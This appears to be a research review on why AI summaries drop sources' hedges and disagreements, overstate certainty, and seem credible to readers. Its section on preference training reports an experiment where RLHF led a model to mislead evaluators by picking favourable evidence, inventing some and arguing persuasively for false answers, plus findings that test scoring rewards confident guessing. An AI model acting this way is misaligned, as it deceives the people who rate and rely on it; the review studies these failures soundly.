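Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had much less success with instructions. They asked three models for short reports on 100 contentious topics and measured the share of claims that one source supported and another contradicted. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share was 51.3% with a basic prompt, 50.4% when the prompt asked the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and 50.2% with detailed rules for doing so. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

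The measure may miss an improvement. It splits a report into single claims, so "A reports 15,000, but B reports 1,500" can become two claims that each conflict with another source. A well-attributed report could therefore score as badly as a one-sided one. Until people read the reports, it will be unclear whether the instructions worked.

A model can't preserve a disagreement that is missing from its input, whatever the prompt. Creanga and colleagues also examined the citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Wallachia and Hungary. Of 119 sources, only two appeared in more than one article. In the Romanian article, 91% of citations supported the Romanian account, so even a perfectly faithful summary of it would make the matter look settled. Editors naturally cite books in their own language, but this still hides the disagreement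 from readers.

One remedy is to search for opposing evidence. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) searched for evidence on both a claim and its negation. For scientific claims checked against medical abstracts, this raised the accuracy of five models by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. Better negations might help more. For the claim that vitamin B12 deficiency increases homocysteine (an amino acid in the blood), the system searched for evidence that a surplus decreases it, which doesn't contradict the claim because both could be true.

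### Whether readers notice

The sentence "About 15,000 Ottomans died" looks the same whether the sources agreed or not. A reader can notice a missing disagreement only if they already know the subject or read sources on both sides.

The available studies of readers address this only indirectly. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people could not reliably distinguish human-written research abstracts from those a model had written or edited, and they preferred the model-edited ones. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), annotators found summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent than human-written ones, but less informative and less faithful. These annotators were told to rate faithfulness separately. Readers who aren't might assume the smoother text is the better summary, particularly since leaving out a conflict between sources can make a text smoother.

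Neither study removed a disagreement from a summary to see whether readers noticed its absence. A direct test would randomly assign people to read a summary of the same conflicting sources that either reports the conflict or omits it, then ask how settled they think the question is. Asking separately whether they suspect anything is missing would distinguish readers who accept a one-sided summary because they noticed the gap but discounted it from those who didn't notice it.

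## Why models write more confidently than their sources

A model can leave out its source's uncertainty, as when a study reports that a drug "may" help patients and the model writes that it does. It can also leave out its own uncertainty, as when it can't tell from a blurred scan whether a trial had 15 patients or 16 but writes "16" without comment.

Dropping a source's "may" and failing to flag a figure the model could hardly read are separate failures, and a model could commit either one without the other. They may also have different causes, so a remedy for one won't necessarily help with the other.

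### Possible causes of lost hedges

Dropping hedges to save words was only part of the reason models overstated certainty in experiments by Belem and colleagues. Asking for a news style still made overstatement more likely after they controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the choice of model. Some overstated wordings are even longer than the original. In one series of paraphrases about possible pneumonia, "could represent" became "are suggested by" and then "is evidenced by".

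Models may also write more confidently than their sources because they imitate the genre they are writing in. Science journalists often remove hedges from findings, and a model trained on many news stories may have learned to do the same. This fits the high distortion in news rewrites. Radiologists, by contrast, have established conventions for grading their uncertainty, and models distorted radiology sentences less often.

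But genre can't be the whole explanation, because models also inflated certainty in plain paraphrases, which called for no particular style, and changed the certainty of findings far more often than the published news stories did. Training data may also help explain the radiology result. A general scientific claim may resemble sentences the model was trained on, so the model may use their familiar, more confident wording, but it has no stock of similar sentences about one patient's lungs.

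Whether a model "believes" a claim is probably not the main reason it changes how certain the claim sounds. Belem and colleagues measured how strongly each model supported or opposed each scientific claim, then compared this with the change in certainty when the model rewrote the claim. If models strengthened the claims they supported and weakened those they opposed, the correlation should have been clearly positive, but it was about −0.1, which is close to no relationship. This evidence is good but not conclusive, since the test depends on how well the researchers could measure a model's beliefs.

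The remaining possible explanation is training on human preferences, which may favor answers that sound decisive. Belem and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes mostly from studies of question answering.

### How preference training can penalize hedges

Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three steps:

1. People compare answers to the same request and choose the better one.
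2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and to give any new answer a score.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

The reward model stands in for human judges because asking people to judge every trial answer would cost too much. Its scores reflect which answers people would probably choose, and those answers are not always true. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the reward model will score them lower, and the language model will learn to hedge less.

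The main evidence that preference training makes models write more confidently comes from models that are now old. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models at different stages of training. Before preference training, the models used more hedges than expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure", and after it they used fewer.

The researchers then tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities, varying the wording of the response. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored highest, averaging 4.03, compared with 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges. Only the differences matter, since the scale has no natural zero. When a model changes "may be" to "is", the result is usually a plain statement, the kind this reward model scored highest.

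The preference data used to train that reward model show a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%), so the raters did not generally prefer certainty.

These figures can't show that raters rejected answers because of the hedges. Writers hedge when they are unsure, so the hedged answers may have been worse. The reward-model test avoids this problem by changing only the wording. It is reasonable to penalize a hedge about a country's capital, which is usually unnecessary, but Zhou and colleagues did not test how reward models score hedges needed to report a study's uncertainty accurately.

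Confident wording can also hide errors from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, on tasks that included summarizing news articles. Paid raters marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a subset more carefully themselves. The raters missed factual errors and misstatements of the source material, especially in assertive answers.

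The raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to give higher scores to the less accurate answers.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which caused the other, since good answers may come across as assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which had undergone extensive preference training, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but they compared a few models that differed in many ways. The most "humble" model was made by Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked.

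In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a small Llama 2 model before and after preference training. The model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on careful judgments of this task and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots.

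| | Evaluators' approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model | Up 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General reward model | Up 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The model's answers were barely more correct than before, so most of the extra approval was unearned. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. The raters whose judgments trained that reward model had no time limit, so more careful rating did not prevent the problem.

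A reader with three minutes and a passage of several thousand words is much like someone reading a summary of a report they haven't opened. But besides sounding sure, the trained model picked out favorable evidence, invented some, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The experiment shows that preference training can make wrong answers more convincing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording.

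None of these studies asked a model to rewrite a hedged source. Preference training also can't affect every model the same way, since GPT-5.4, when writing news, lowered the certainty of scientific findings about twice as often as it raised it. No experiment has yet shown how much of the inflation comes from preference training and how much from compression, genre or belief. Researchers could test this by giving the same hedged sentences to one model at each stage of training, while holding the length and style of the rewrites constant.

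### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also train models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, compare models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer scores nothing. They argue that this scoring is a major reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it.

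Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, its expected score from guessing is:

Expected score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60. The model that guesses gets about 4 more right and scores about 64, with no penalty for its roughly 36 false statements.

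A penalty for errors changes this. If each wrong answer costs c points, the expected score from guessing is p − c × (1 − p), which is above zero only when:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a 3-point penalty, the threshold is 75%. In the example, a 1-point penalty leaves the honest model's score at 60 and cuts the guesser's to 60 + 4 − 36 = 28.

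OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives results from SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Oumi later used to test AI Overviews. The last column below shows those results with the 1-point penalty applied.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
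| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on the usual measure. But only 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% of GPT-5-thinking-mini's.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), widely cited tests including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench give no credit for expressing uncertainty. This matters less for tests such as SWE-bench, where a model has to repair software and the repair either works or doesn't.

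In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same research, Vempala proposes negative marks for errors and zero for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and co-authors suggest in a later Nature paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that existing tests state the penalty for errors in their instructions. A good model would then hold back more often when the penalty is larger. The researchers want to change the main tests rather than add special ones for hallucination, because developers compete on the main ones.

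The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of models' overconfidence comes from tests. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions even though the usual scoring gives no credit for declining, so developers can evidently resist the incentive to build models that guess.

The argument also explains guessing better than it explains lost hedges. A test that checks only whether the final answer is right may give "possibly Nouakchott" the same mark as "Nouakchott". And a model summarizing a document that contains the word "may" can keep that word without guessing anything.

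### Whether a model's hedges match its own confidence

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The changing answers suggest that the model had no firm basis for any of them, but a reader who saw only one answer could not have told this from the text.

Researchers use the same idea to estimate a model's internal confidence. They ask a question many times and count how many of the other answers contradict the one they are checking:

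Internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all other answers)

Each of the three birthdays contradicts the other two, so the model's internal confidence in each is 1 − 2 ÷ 2 = 0. A model can also have high internal confidence in a false answer if it repeats the same mistake every time. If it then states the mistake firmly, its wording accurately reflects its confidence but misleads the reader.

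In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used this measure on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They allowed for a model using "perhaps" consistently but differently from people, in which case readers could learn what the word means in that model's writing. For each hedge, they calculated each model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it.

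Within one set of questions, these averages were fairly stable. They predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied averages from one set to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different hedges also had similar averages, so a model's choice of "perhaps" over "probably" revealed little about its confidence.

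Most models ranked their expressions of confidence in a similar order across different sets of questions, partly because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with the unhedged sentences and 0.27 without them, so whether this model hedged was much more informative than which hedge it chose. That was not true of every model, as the correlation for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B hardly changed without the unhedged sentences.

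Some hedging may not reflect doubt about any particular claim. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 150 essays by people with 75 by models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' essays contained about twice as much of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, language that sounds uncertain without tying the uncertainty to evidence. But this difference may come largely from the prompt, because the models were prompted to "engage honestly with uncertainty" and the human authors had no such instruction.

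### Asking for uncertainty and training for it

Asking a model to express uncertainty produces more uncertain language. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, about 5% of answers to multiple-choice questions indicated how sure the model was, and this share rose to 65% when the prompt asked for it. The added wording was somewhat informative, since hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty were right more often, though still only 53% of the time.

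Developers also give more general instructions in written standards for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. But a model still has to learn to follow such a standard, and if the reward model penalizes hedges, training will work against any rule that asks for them.

Another approach is to reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had small models attach a confidence score to each sentence of an answer. The models earned a higher reward when these scores were close to their internal confidence. The reward also depended on accuracy, so a model couldn't gain by answering the questions worse.

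The "metacognitive feedback" is a further step in which the model predicts what share of its confidence scores will be close enough. The researchers compare this prediction with the actual share:

Self-assessment = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a model predicts 90% and the actual share is 50%, its self-assessment score is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. For answers whose confidence scores match better than average, the training multiplies that advantage by 1 plus the self-assessment score. A perfect prediction doubles the advantage, and the 90% prediction multiplies it by 1.84. Finally, a separate model turns the confidence scores into hedges and edits them into the text.

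The table shows how well expressed confidence matched internal confidence, averaged across ten tests. A score of 1 is a perfect match. "Ordinary training" used the same rewards without the self-assessment.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | With metacognitive feedback | After conversion to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

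For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. Most of the Llama model's gain came from ordinary training, but the Qwen model improved only with the metacognitive feedback. After training, both signaled doubt better than the larger models but made more errors. They answered 41% and 57% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78%.

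The conversion to words is also rewriting, and it barely changed the scores. The model doing it received suitable hedges for each sentence, much more specific guidance than the instruction to preserve certainty that Belem and colleagues tested. Giving a summarizing model a list of the hedges in its source might similarly help, though Liu and colleagues did not try this.

Training a model to match its wording to its internal confidence would not necessarily stop it from dropping a source's hedges. If the model changes "may help" to "helps" every time it summarizes a study, its summaries agree with one another, so its internal confidence in "helps" is high and the training would not lead it to restore the "may". Only a comparison with the source would reveal the error.

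## What makes a summary look trustworthy

A reader who has only the summary can't compare it with the source. If the reader also doesn't know the subject, they have to judge the summary by other signs, such as how it is written and whether it cites anything.

*Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists five things people consider when judging a claim: whether it fits what they already know, whether it is consistent and plausible, whether evidence supports it, whether other people accept it, and whether its source is credible. These are sensible tests, but a wrong AI summary can appear to pass all of them. Leaving out a conflict between sources makes a text more consistent. A link beside a sentence looks like evidence, even if the linked page is about something else. The phrase "studies show" suggests wide acceptance when there may be only one study.

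### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Claims also tend to seem truer when they are easier to take in. Psychologists call this experience of ease processing fluency, and it depends on more than good prose. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists influences that have no bearing on whether a claim is true, such as the contrast between letters and background, the font, the legibility of handwriting and, in speech, how familiar the speaker's accent is.

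In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which is easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which is harder. The students more often judged a statement true when its color was easy to read.

Psychologists usually report the size of such an effect as a standardized difference, called d:

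d = (average for easier statements − average for harder statements) ÷ standard deviation

The effect size d is the difference between two average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. A d of 0 means no effect, and for the colored statements d was only about 0.13. As a rough guide, if ratings follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen easy-to-read statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen hard-to-read one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if color made no difference.

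Even this small effect may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied the color contrast of statements in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they did not judge those statements truer. After combining their results with published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

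The evidence on repetition is much stronger. People rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the larger effects that small studies tend to report, it estimated the effect at 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44) on a measure called g, which is nearly the same as d. By the same rough guide, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time.

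The effect is well established, but its size is less certain than the interval suggests. Results varied widely between studies, and Ye and colleagues had to estimate missing standard deviations for 136 of the 366 results they combined. Their estimate of the effect ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on how they filled in those figures. They also cite a review in which 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results, which suggests that experiments without significant results often go unpublished.

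Repeating a statement can make it seem truer, even to people who know the relevant facts or are paid to be accurate, though not reliably when the statement is extremely implausible. A plausible error in an AI Overview could therefore seem more credible when a chatbot repeats it the next day, even if both answers came from the same web page.

Ye and colleagues note that ease can be a legitimate sign of truth, and that the tendency to treat it as one reverses in people who have come to associate ease with falsehood. This suggests that people learn from experience what ease means. A clear account of a medical trial used to be fairly good evidence that its writer had understood the trial. A language model can write just as clearly about a trial it has misread, so clarity is now weaker evidence of understanding.

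However, these experiments mostly used short, separate statements and varied their color or how often people saw them. They can't show how much smooth writing increases readers' trust in a summary.

### A text relayed 100 times

A closer test has people read texts that a model has rewritten. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash repeatedly, as in the telephone game. The model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each fresh copy of the model then received only the previous message and the same instruction, for 100 relays. Finally, the model wrote a version for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 separate chains for each text.

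One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 items in the article, including names, dates, figures, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 items (34%) survived all 100 relays, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays. The city's name survived in every chain. About half the hedges disappeared in the first relay, and half the quotations and percentages were gone within three.

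To test how relaying changes certainty, the researchers wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The wording ranged from cautious (a link "remains speculative") to assertive (the benefits are a "mathematical fact"). The texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for certainty on a scale from 0 to 10, but after 100 relays all ten were close to 4.4. The hedged texts gained up to 1.8 points and the assertive ones lost up to 2.6.

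This result looks different from the one-sided inflation that Belem and colleagues found in most models, particularly when a model repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences. The choice of texts may partly explain the difference. Half of the sweetener texts were already confident, and a summary can hardly be more certain than a text that calls doubt "pure delusion". The models that Belem and colleagues tested also often toned down the most certain scientific findings. Cautious claims are far more common in real research papers than "mathematical facts", so if models pull claims toward a middle level of certainty, their summaries of research would usually be more certain than the papers.

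Another text set out three perspectives on how freely organizations should use personal data. On average, only 0.91 of the three survived in the relayed versions. The share of texts acknowledging that every approach involves trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. The count of perspectives is crude, because a perspective counted as surviving only if the text still contained at least two of its keywords, and a model could have expressed the same view in other words. But the relayed versions also increasingly replaced descriptions of views that people hold ("one perspective emphasizes") with "frameworks" and numbered lists that didn't attribute the views to anyone.

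The researchers also relayed texts with four arguments each, about new apartment buildings or a controversial speaker at a university. Arguments that people are thought to find more persuasive kept 25% of their key phrases, compared with 14% for weaker ones. Arguments for and against a proposal survived about equally, so the relays showed little political slant. But they favored arguments that readers would probably have thought of anyway.

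A text would normally go through far fewer than 100 relays, but some changes happen in only one. After 100 relays, 96% of the versions of an anxious post about moving to a new city still came across mainly as anxious. When the model then prepared the post for a human reader, that share fell to 27%, and most of the versions that changed became hopeful.

### How readers judged the relayed sweetener texts

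For each kind of text, about 200 people read either the original or a relayed version. Those in the sweetener study read one hedged and one assertive text, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with six statements.

| Statement | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
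| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| I would share this | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Readers trusted the relayed version of both texts more, although relaying had made one text more certain and the other less. Greater certainty therefore can't fully explain the rise in trust. Readers may prefer a moderate tone, since they found the author's confidence more appropriate in both relayed versions.

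But the relays had changed the content as well as the tone. The original hedged text called any connection with weight "merely hypothetical" and mentioned only "scattered observations". The relayed version begins "Recent research suggests". It then states that people typically cancel out the saved calories by eating more later in the day, where the original had said only that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The model had turned a vague possibility into a research finding, so anyone who trusted the new version because it mentioned research was misled about the original.

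The assertive text changed in the opposite way. The original claimed that the effect on weight was "certain and beyond question". The relayed version is a single sentence stating that people use sweeteners to help reduce calories and manage their weight, which is plainly true. Readers trusted the relayed version more, and that added trust seems deserved. Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that readers may trust relayed text more than it deserves, but they did not compare the ratings with the accuracy of the texts.

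They also point out that people who read the relayed hedged text found it more convincing but were no more willing to use sweeteners, and suggest that sounding authoritative may affect ratings more than decisions. A simpler explanation is that the relayed text said sweeteners "may not be as effective as many hope", so the readers it convinced had less reason to use them.

The originals were also badly written. Hardly any scientist would write, "It is perhaps theoretically possible to view artificial sweeteners as vague alternatives to sugar". Almost any rewrite of that sentence would seem more credible, so the gain for a normally hedged abstract would probably be smaller than the 0.64 points measured here.

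### What readers learned, and what they noticed

People who read the original library article answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for people who read the relayed version. The relayed version left out two of the answers, so the lower score was not a failure of memory.

| Question | Answer in the relayed version? | Correct after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| How much will the city invest? | Yes | 78% |
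| What share of residents support the plan? | Yes | 88% |
| How many jobs will it create? | No | 2% |
| Who called the timeline unrealistic? | No | 1% |

Readers could answer the question about jobs by saying that the article had not provided the information. That answer was true of the relayed version but still counted as wrong. The 42% therefore measures how much the text conveyed, not how carefully people read it.

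The answers to the last question suggest that an omission can lead readers to a false belief, which is worse than missing information. In the original, Councilman Robert Tran, who had voted against the plan, argued that the timeline was unrealistic. The relayed version left out Tran and stated without attribution that the project faced "a high probability of schedule delays". The printed question offers three names and no option for missing information, so random guessing would have produced about 33% correct answers, but only 1% chose Tran. Mayor Elena Vasquez was the only one of the three named in the relayed version, so most readers probably attributed the criticism to her, although she had said she would sign the measure.

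The relays also introduced errors. Tran had mentioned an earlier parks project that went 40% over budget. In the relayed version, the libraries face "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". That version also gives January 2024 as the start date, though the article didn't give a year and 2024 doesn't fit its two-year schedule. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression, in which the model deletes information without replacing it. That description fits most of what was lost, but not these errors, which are harder for a reader to suspect than omissions because they look like precise facts.

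In another of their studies, a short post about moving to Seattle for a new job gained a requirement for housing near a light-rail line when it was relayed, and the writer's last day at the old job became the first day at the new one. The relayed post also called the writer "a user", and readers unsurprisingly found it less genuine than the original. But they were slightly more willing to share it (2.80 against 2.20 on the 7-point scale).

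Readers noticed that some things were missing. Those who saw the relayed library article were less likely to feel informed enough to form an opinion (2.86 against 3.49). The relayed text about personal data scored lower for presenting several perspectives fairly (4.85 against 5.90) and for helping people understand the issue (3.39 against 4.71). Fairness ratings for the text about the university speaker fell from 6.46 to 4.46, a very large effect (d = 1.78).

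That last text, however, had lost nearly everything. The original gave an argument for each of four considerations, but the relayed version only named them in two sentences. Readers can tell when a text is that thin. It is much harder to notice that a "might" is missing, or that an opponent's opinion is now stated as fact, because the sentence still looks complete.

The personal data study also offers evidence on whether a question seems more settled when a summary leaves out the people who disagree. Readers of both versions gave the same average answer (3.72) when asked whether the issue has a correct answer that reasonable people should accept. This is mildly reassuring, but the relayed version still listed trade-offs, so a summary that gave only one side might have a different effect.

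Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relayed text seems more credible while informing people less. Their data support each finding, but only people who read about sweeteners rated credibility, and only people who read about libraries took the factual test. The study therefore doesn't show that the same text became both more credible and less informative. It also used only one model and showed readers only one relayed version of each text. It didn't test versions shortened by a person, and a good editor might have raised the credibility of the sweetener texts by as much.

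### Numbers, citations and explanations

The words "Recent research suggests" make the relayed sweetener text look sourced, though they don't identify any research. Real links make a summary look even more trustworthy because they seem to provide evidence and a credible source, two of the things Schwarz lists. But in the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, overviews with citations scored no better than those without, so links alone are no reason to trust an answer more.

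Precise figures can also make a summary look trustworthy. In *LLM or Human?*, a study of how readers judge research abstracts, one participant complained that an abstract had no numbers, "which makes it not trustworthy". Another took numbers as a sign that a person had written the text. Readers have good reason to want numbers, which can show how large an effect is. But a rewrite can keep a figure and attach it to the wrong thing, as happened with the parks project's 40%.

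An explanation gives readers more to judge, especially whether the reasoning is consistent. According to the research reviewed in *LLM or Human?*, explanations can increase trust, but they have mixed effects on whether people rely on AI at the right times. One reason may be that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. When the same model writes both the claim and the explanation, their consistency is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. Extra length can also raise readers' confidence without making an answer more accurate.

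### Labels saying that AI wrote the text

*LLM or Human?* reviews earlier experiments, most of which found that readers trust a text less when it is labeled as AI-written. In one, people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI". In another, students preferred correct answers from ChatGPT to those of experts until they learned which were which. Across 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in the person or organization using it.

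However, readers who think less of an author don't necessarily doubt what a summary says. In another experiment, by Rae, readers trusted the quality of the writing equally with and without an AI label, but thought less of the qualifications and effort of whoever had used AI.

*LLM or Human?* itself reports the opposite of the usual penalty. Its 69 participants all had some expertise in machine learning, and most held or were working toward a doctorate. They judged abstracts of machine-learning papers written before ChatGPT was released. Each paper had three versions: the authors' own abstract, the same abstract edited by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the model had written from the full paper. About half of the participants were told who had written each abstract, and the others had to guess. Everyone rated the abstracts on 18 statements, which the researchers combined into five scores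 from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. These were the average scores for trust:

| Abstract | Readers not told | Readers told |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by the authors, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that disclosure raised trust in all three kinds of abstract, including those written entirely by the model. The figures support this for the two kinds that people had helped to write, but trust in the model's own abstracts rose by only 0.03, from 0.51 to 0.54. The conclusion seems to be based on 0.54 being significantly above neutral when 0.51 was not, which doesn't test the difference between the two scores. A more cautious reading is that trust rose when readers learned that a person had been involved, and barely changed when they learned that nobody had.

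The higher ratings for labeled abstracts may not apply to the general public. About 39% of the participants belonged to a group that strongly favored disclosing the use of AI in research, so they may have taken a label as a sign of honesty. The researchers suggest another reason for the higher ratings. Readers who didn't know whether a person or AI had written the abstract spent their effort looking for signs of AI, such as robotic phrasing, while those who knew paid more attention to whether the abstract gave results.

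Labels affected choices too. After rating one version, participants saw all three and picked a favorite. Among those told who had written each version, 55% chose the abstract that the model had edited. Those who had to guess showed no significant preference. The overall preference for edited abstracts therefore came mainly from readers who knew which abstracts were edited, and it may reflect the appeal of a human author with AI help as much as smoother prose.

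### When readers guess that AI wrote it

Most summaries in emails, articles and reports carry no label, so readers have to guess who or what wrote them. The participants who had to guess were right about 35 of 98 abstracts (36%), hardly better than the 33% expected from chance. They answered "written by AI" only 10 times, and 3 of those answers were correct. They attributed 20 of the 33 abstracts that the model had written alone to a human author working without AI.

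Participants' reasons show why they misjudged who had written the abstracts. One praised a model's abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Another blamed AI for the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in an abstract that a person had written. They seemed to take clear writing as a sign of understanding and awkward writing as a sign of a machine. Current models are unlikely to be easier to identify, since even a small model from 2024 was this hard.

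Readers did not clearly trust an abstract less when they believed AI had written it. Abstracts they thought were AI-written scored 0.44 for trust, and those they thought were human-written scored 0.32. Neither score was significantly above neutral. For clarity, the scores were 0.59, which was significantly above neutral, and 0.53. The researchers describe a preference for abstracts that people believed to be human-written, and those abstracts did score higher for being comprehensive, engaging and concise.

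None of these gaps is good evidence of a preference either way. The scores for supposedly AI-written abstracts come from only ten guesses, and the researchers again compared each score with a neutral rating, not with the other scores. They also acknowledge that readers' opinions of an abstract could have influenced their guesses about who wrote it. Someone who associates AI with tidy writing may guess that a clear text is AI-written, and someone who expects AI to write badly may assume that a person wrote a good abstract.

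A correct AI label can't help readers tell accurate summaries from inaccurate ones, because it appears on both. A label about the claim itself can help more. Ye and colleagues cite research in which marking false statements as "disputed" did little to weaken the effect of repetition, while more explicit labels such as "false" removed it. But someone has to check a claim before labeling it false, which isn't necessary for a notice that AI wrote the text.

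## How far readers' confidence departs from accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues measured whether readers trust AI answers too much, which ratings of trust can't show. They had 301 people in the United States estimate the chance that each of 40 answers was correct, based on the model's explanation. Some judged answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and others judged GPT-4o-mini's short answers to trivia questions.

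Participants never saw the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured it as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, after scaling the probabilities for A, B, C and D to add up to 1. For trivia questions, they showed the model its answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

The table shows results for the models' ordinary explanations. Lower calibration errors and higher AUCs are better.

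| Model and questions | Answers correct | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 63% | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers' confidence was off by more than a quarter of the scale, mostly because they trusted the answers too much. On the trivia questions, their error was close to the model's. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimated all three models, but the evidence is much weaker for GPT-4o-mini.

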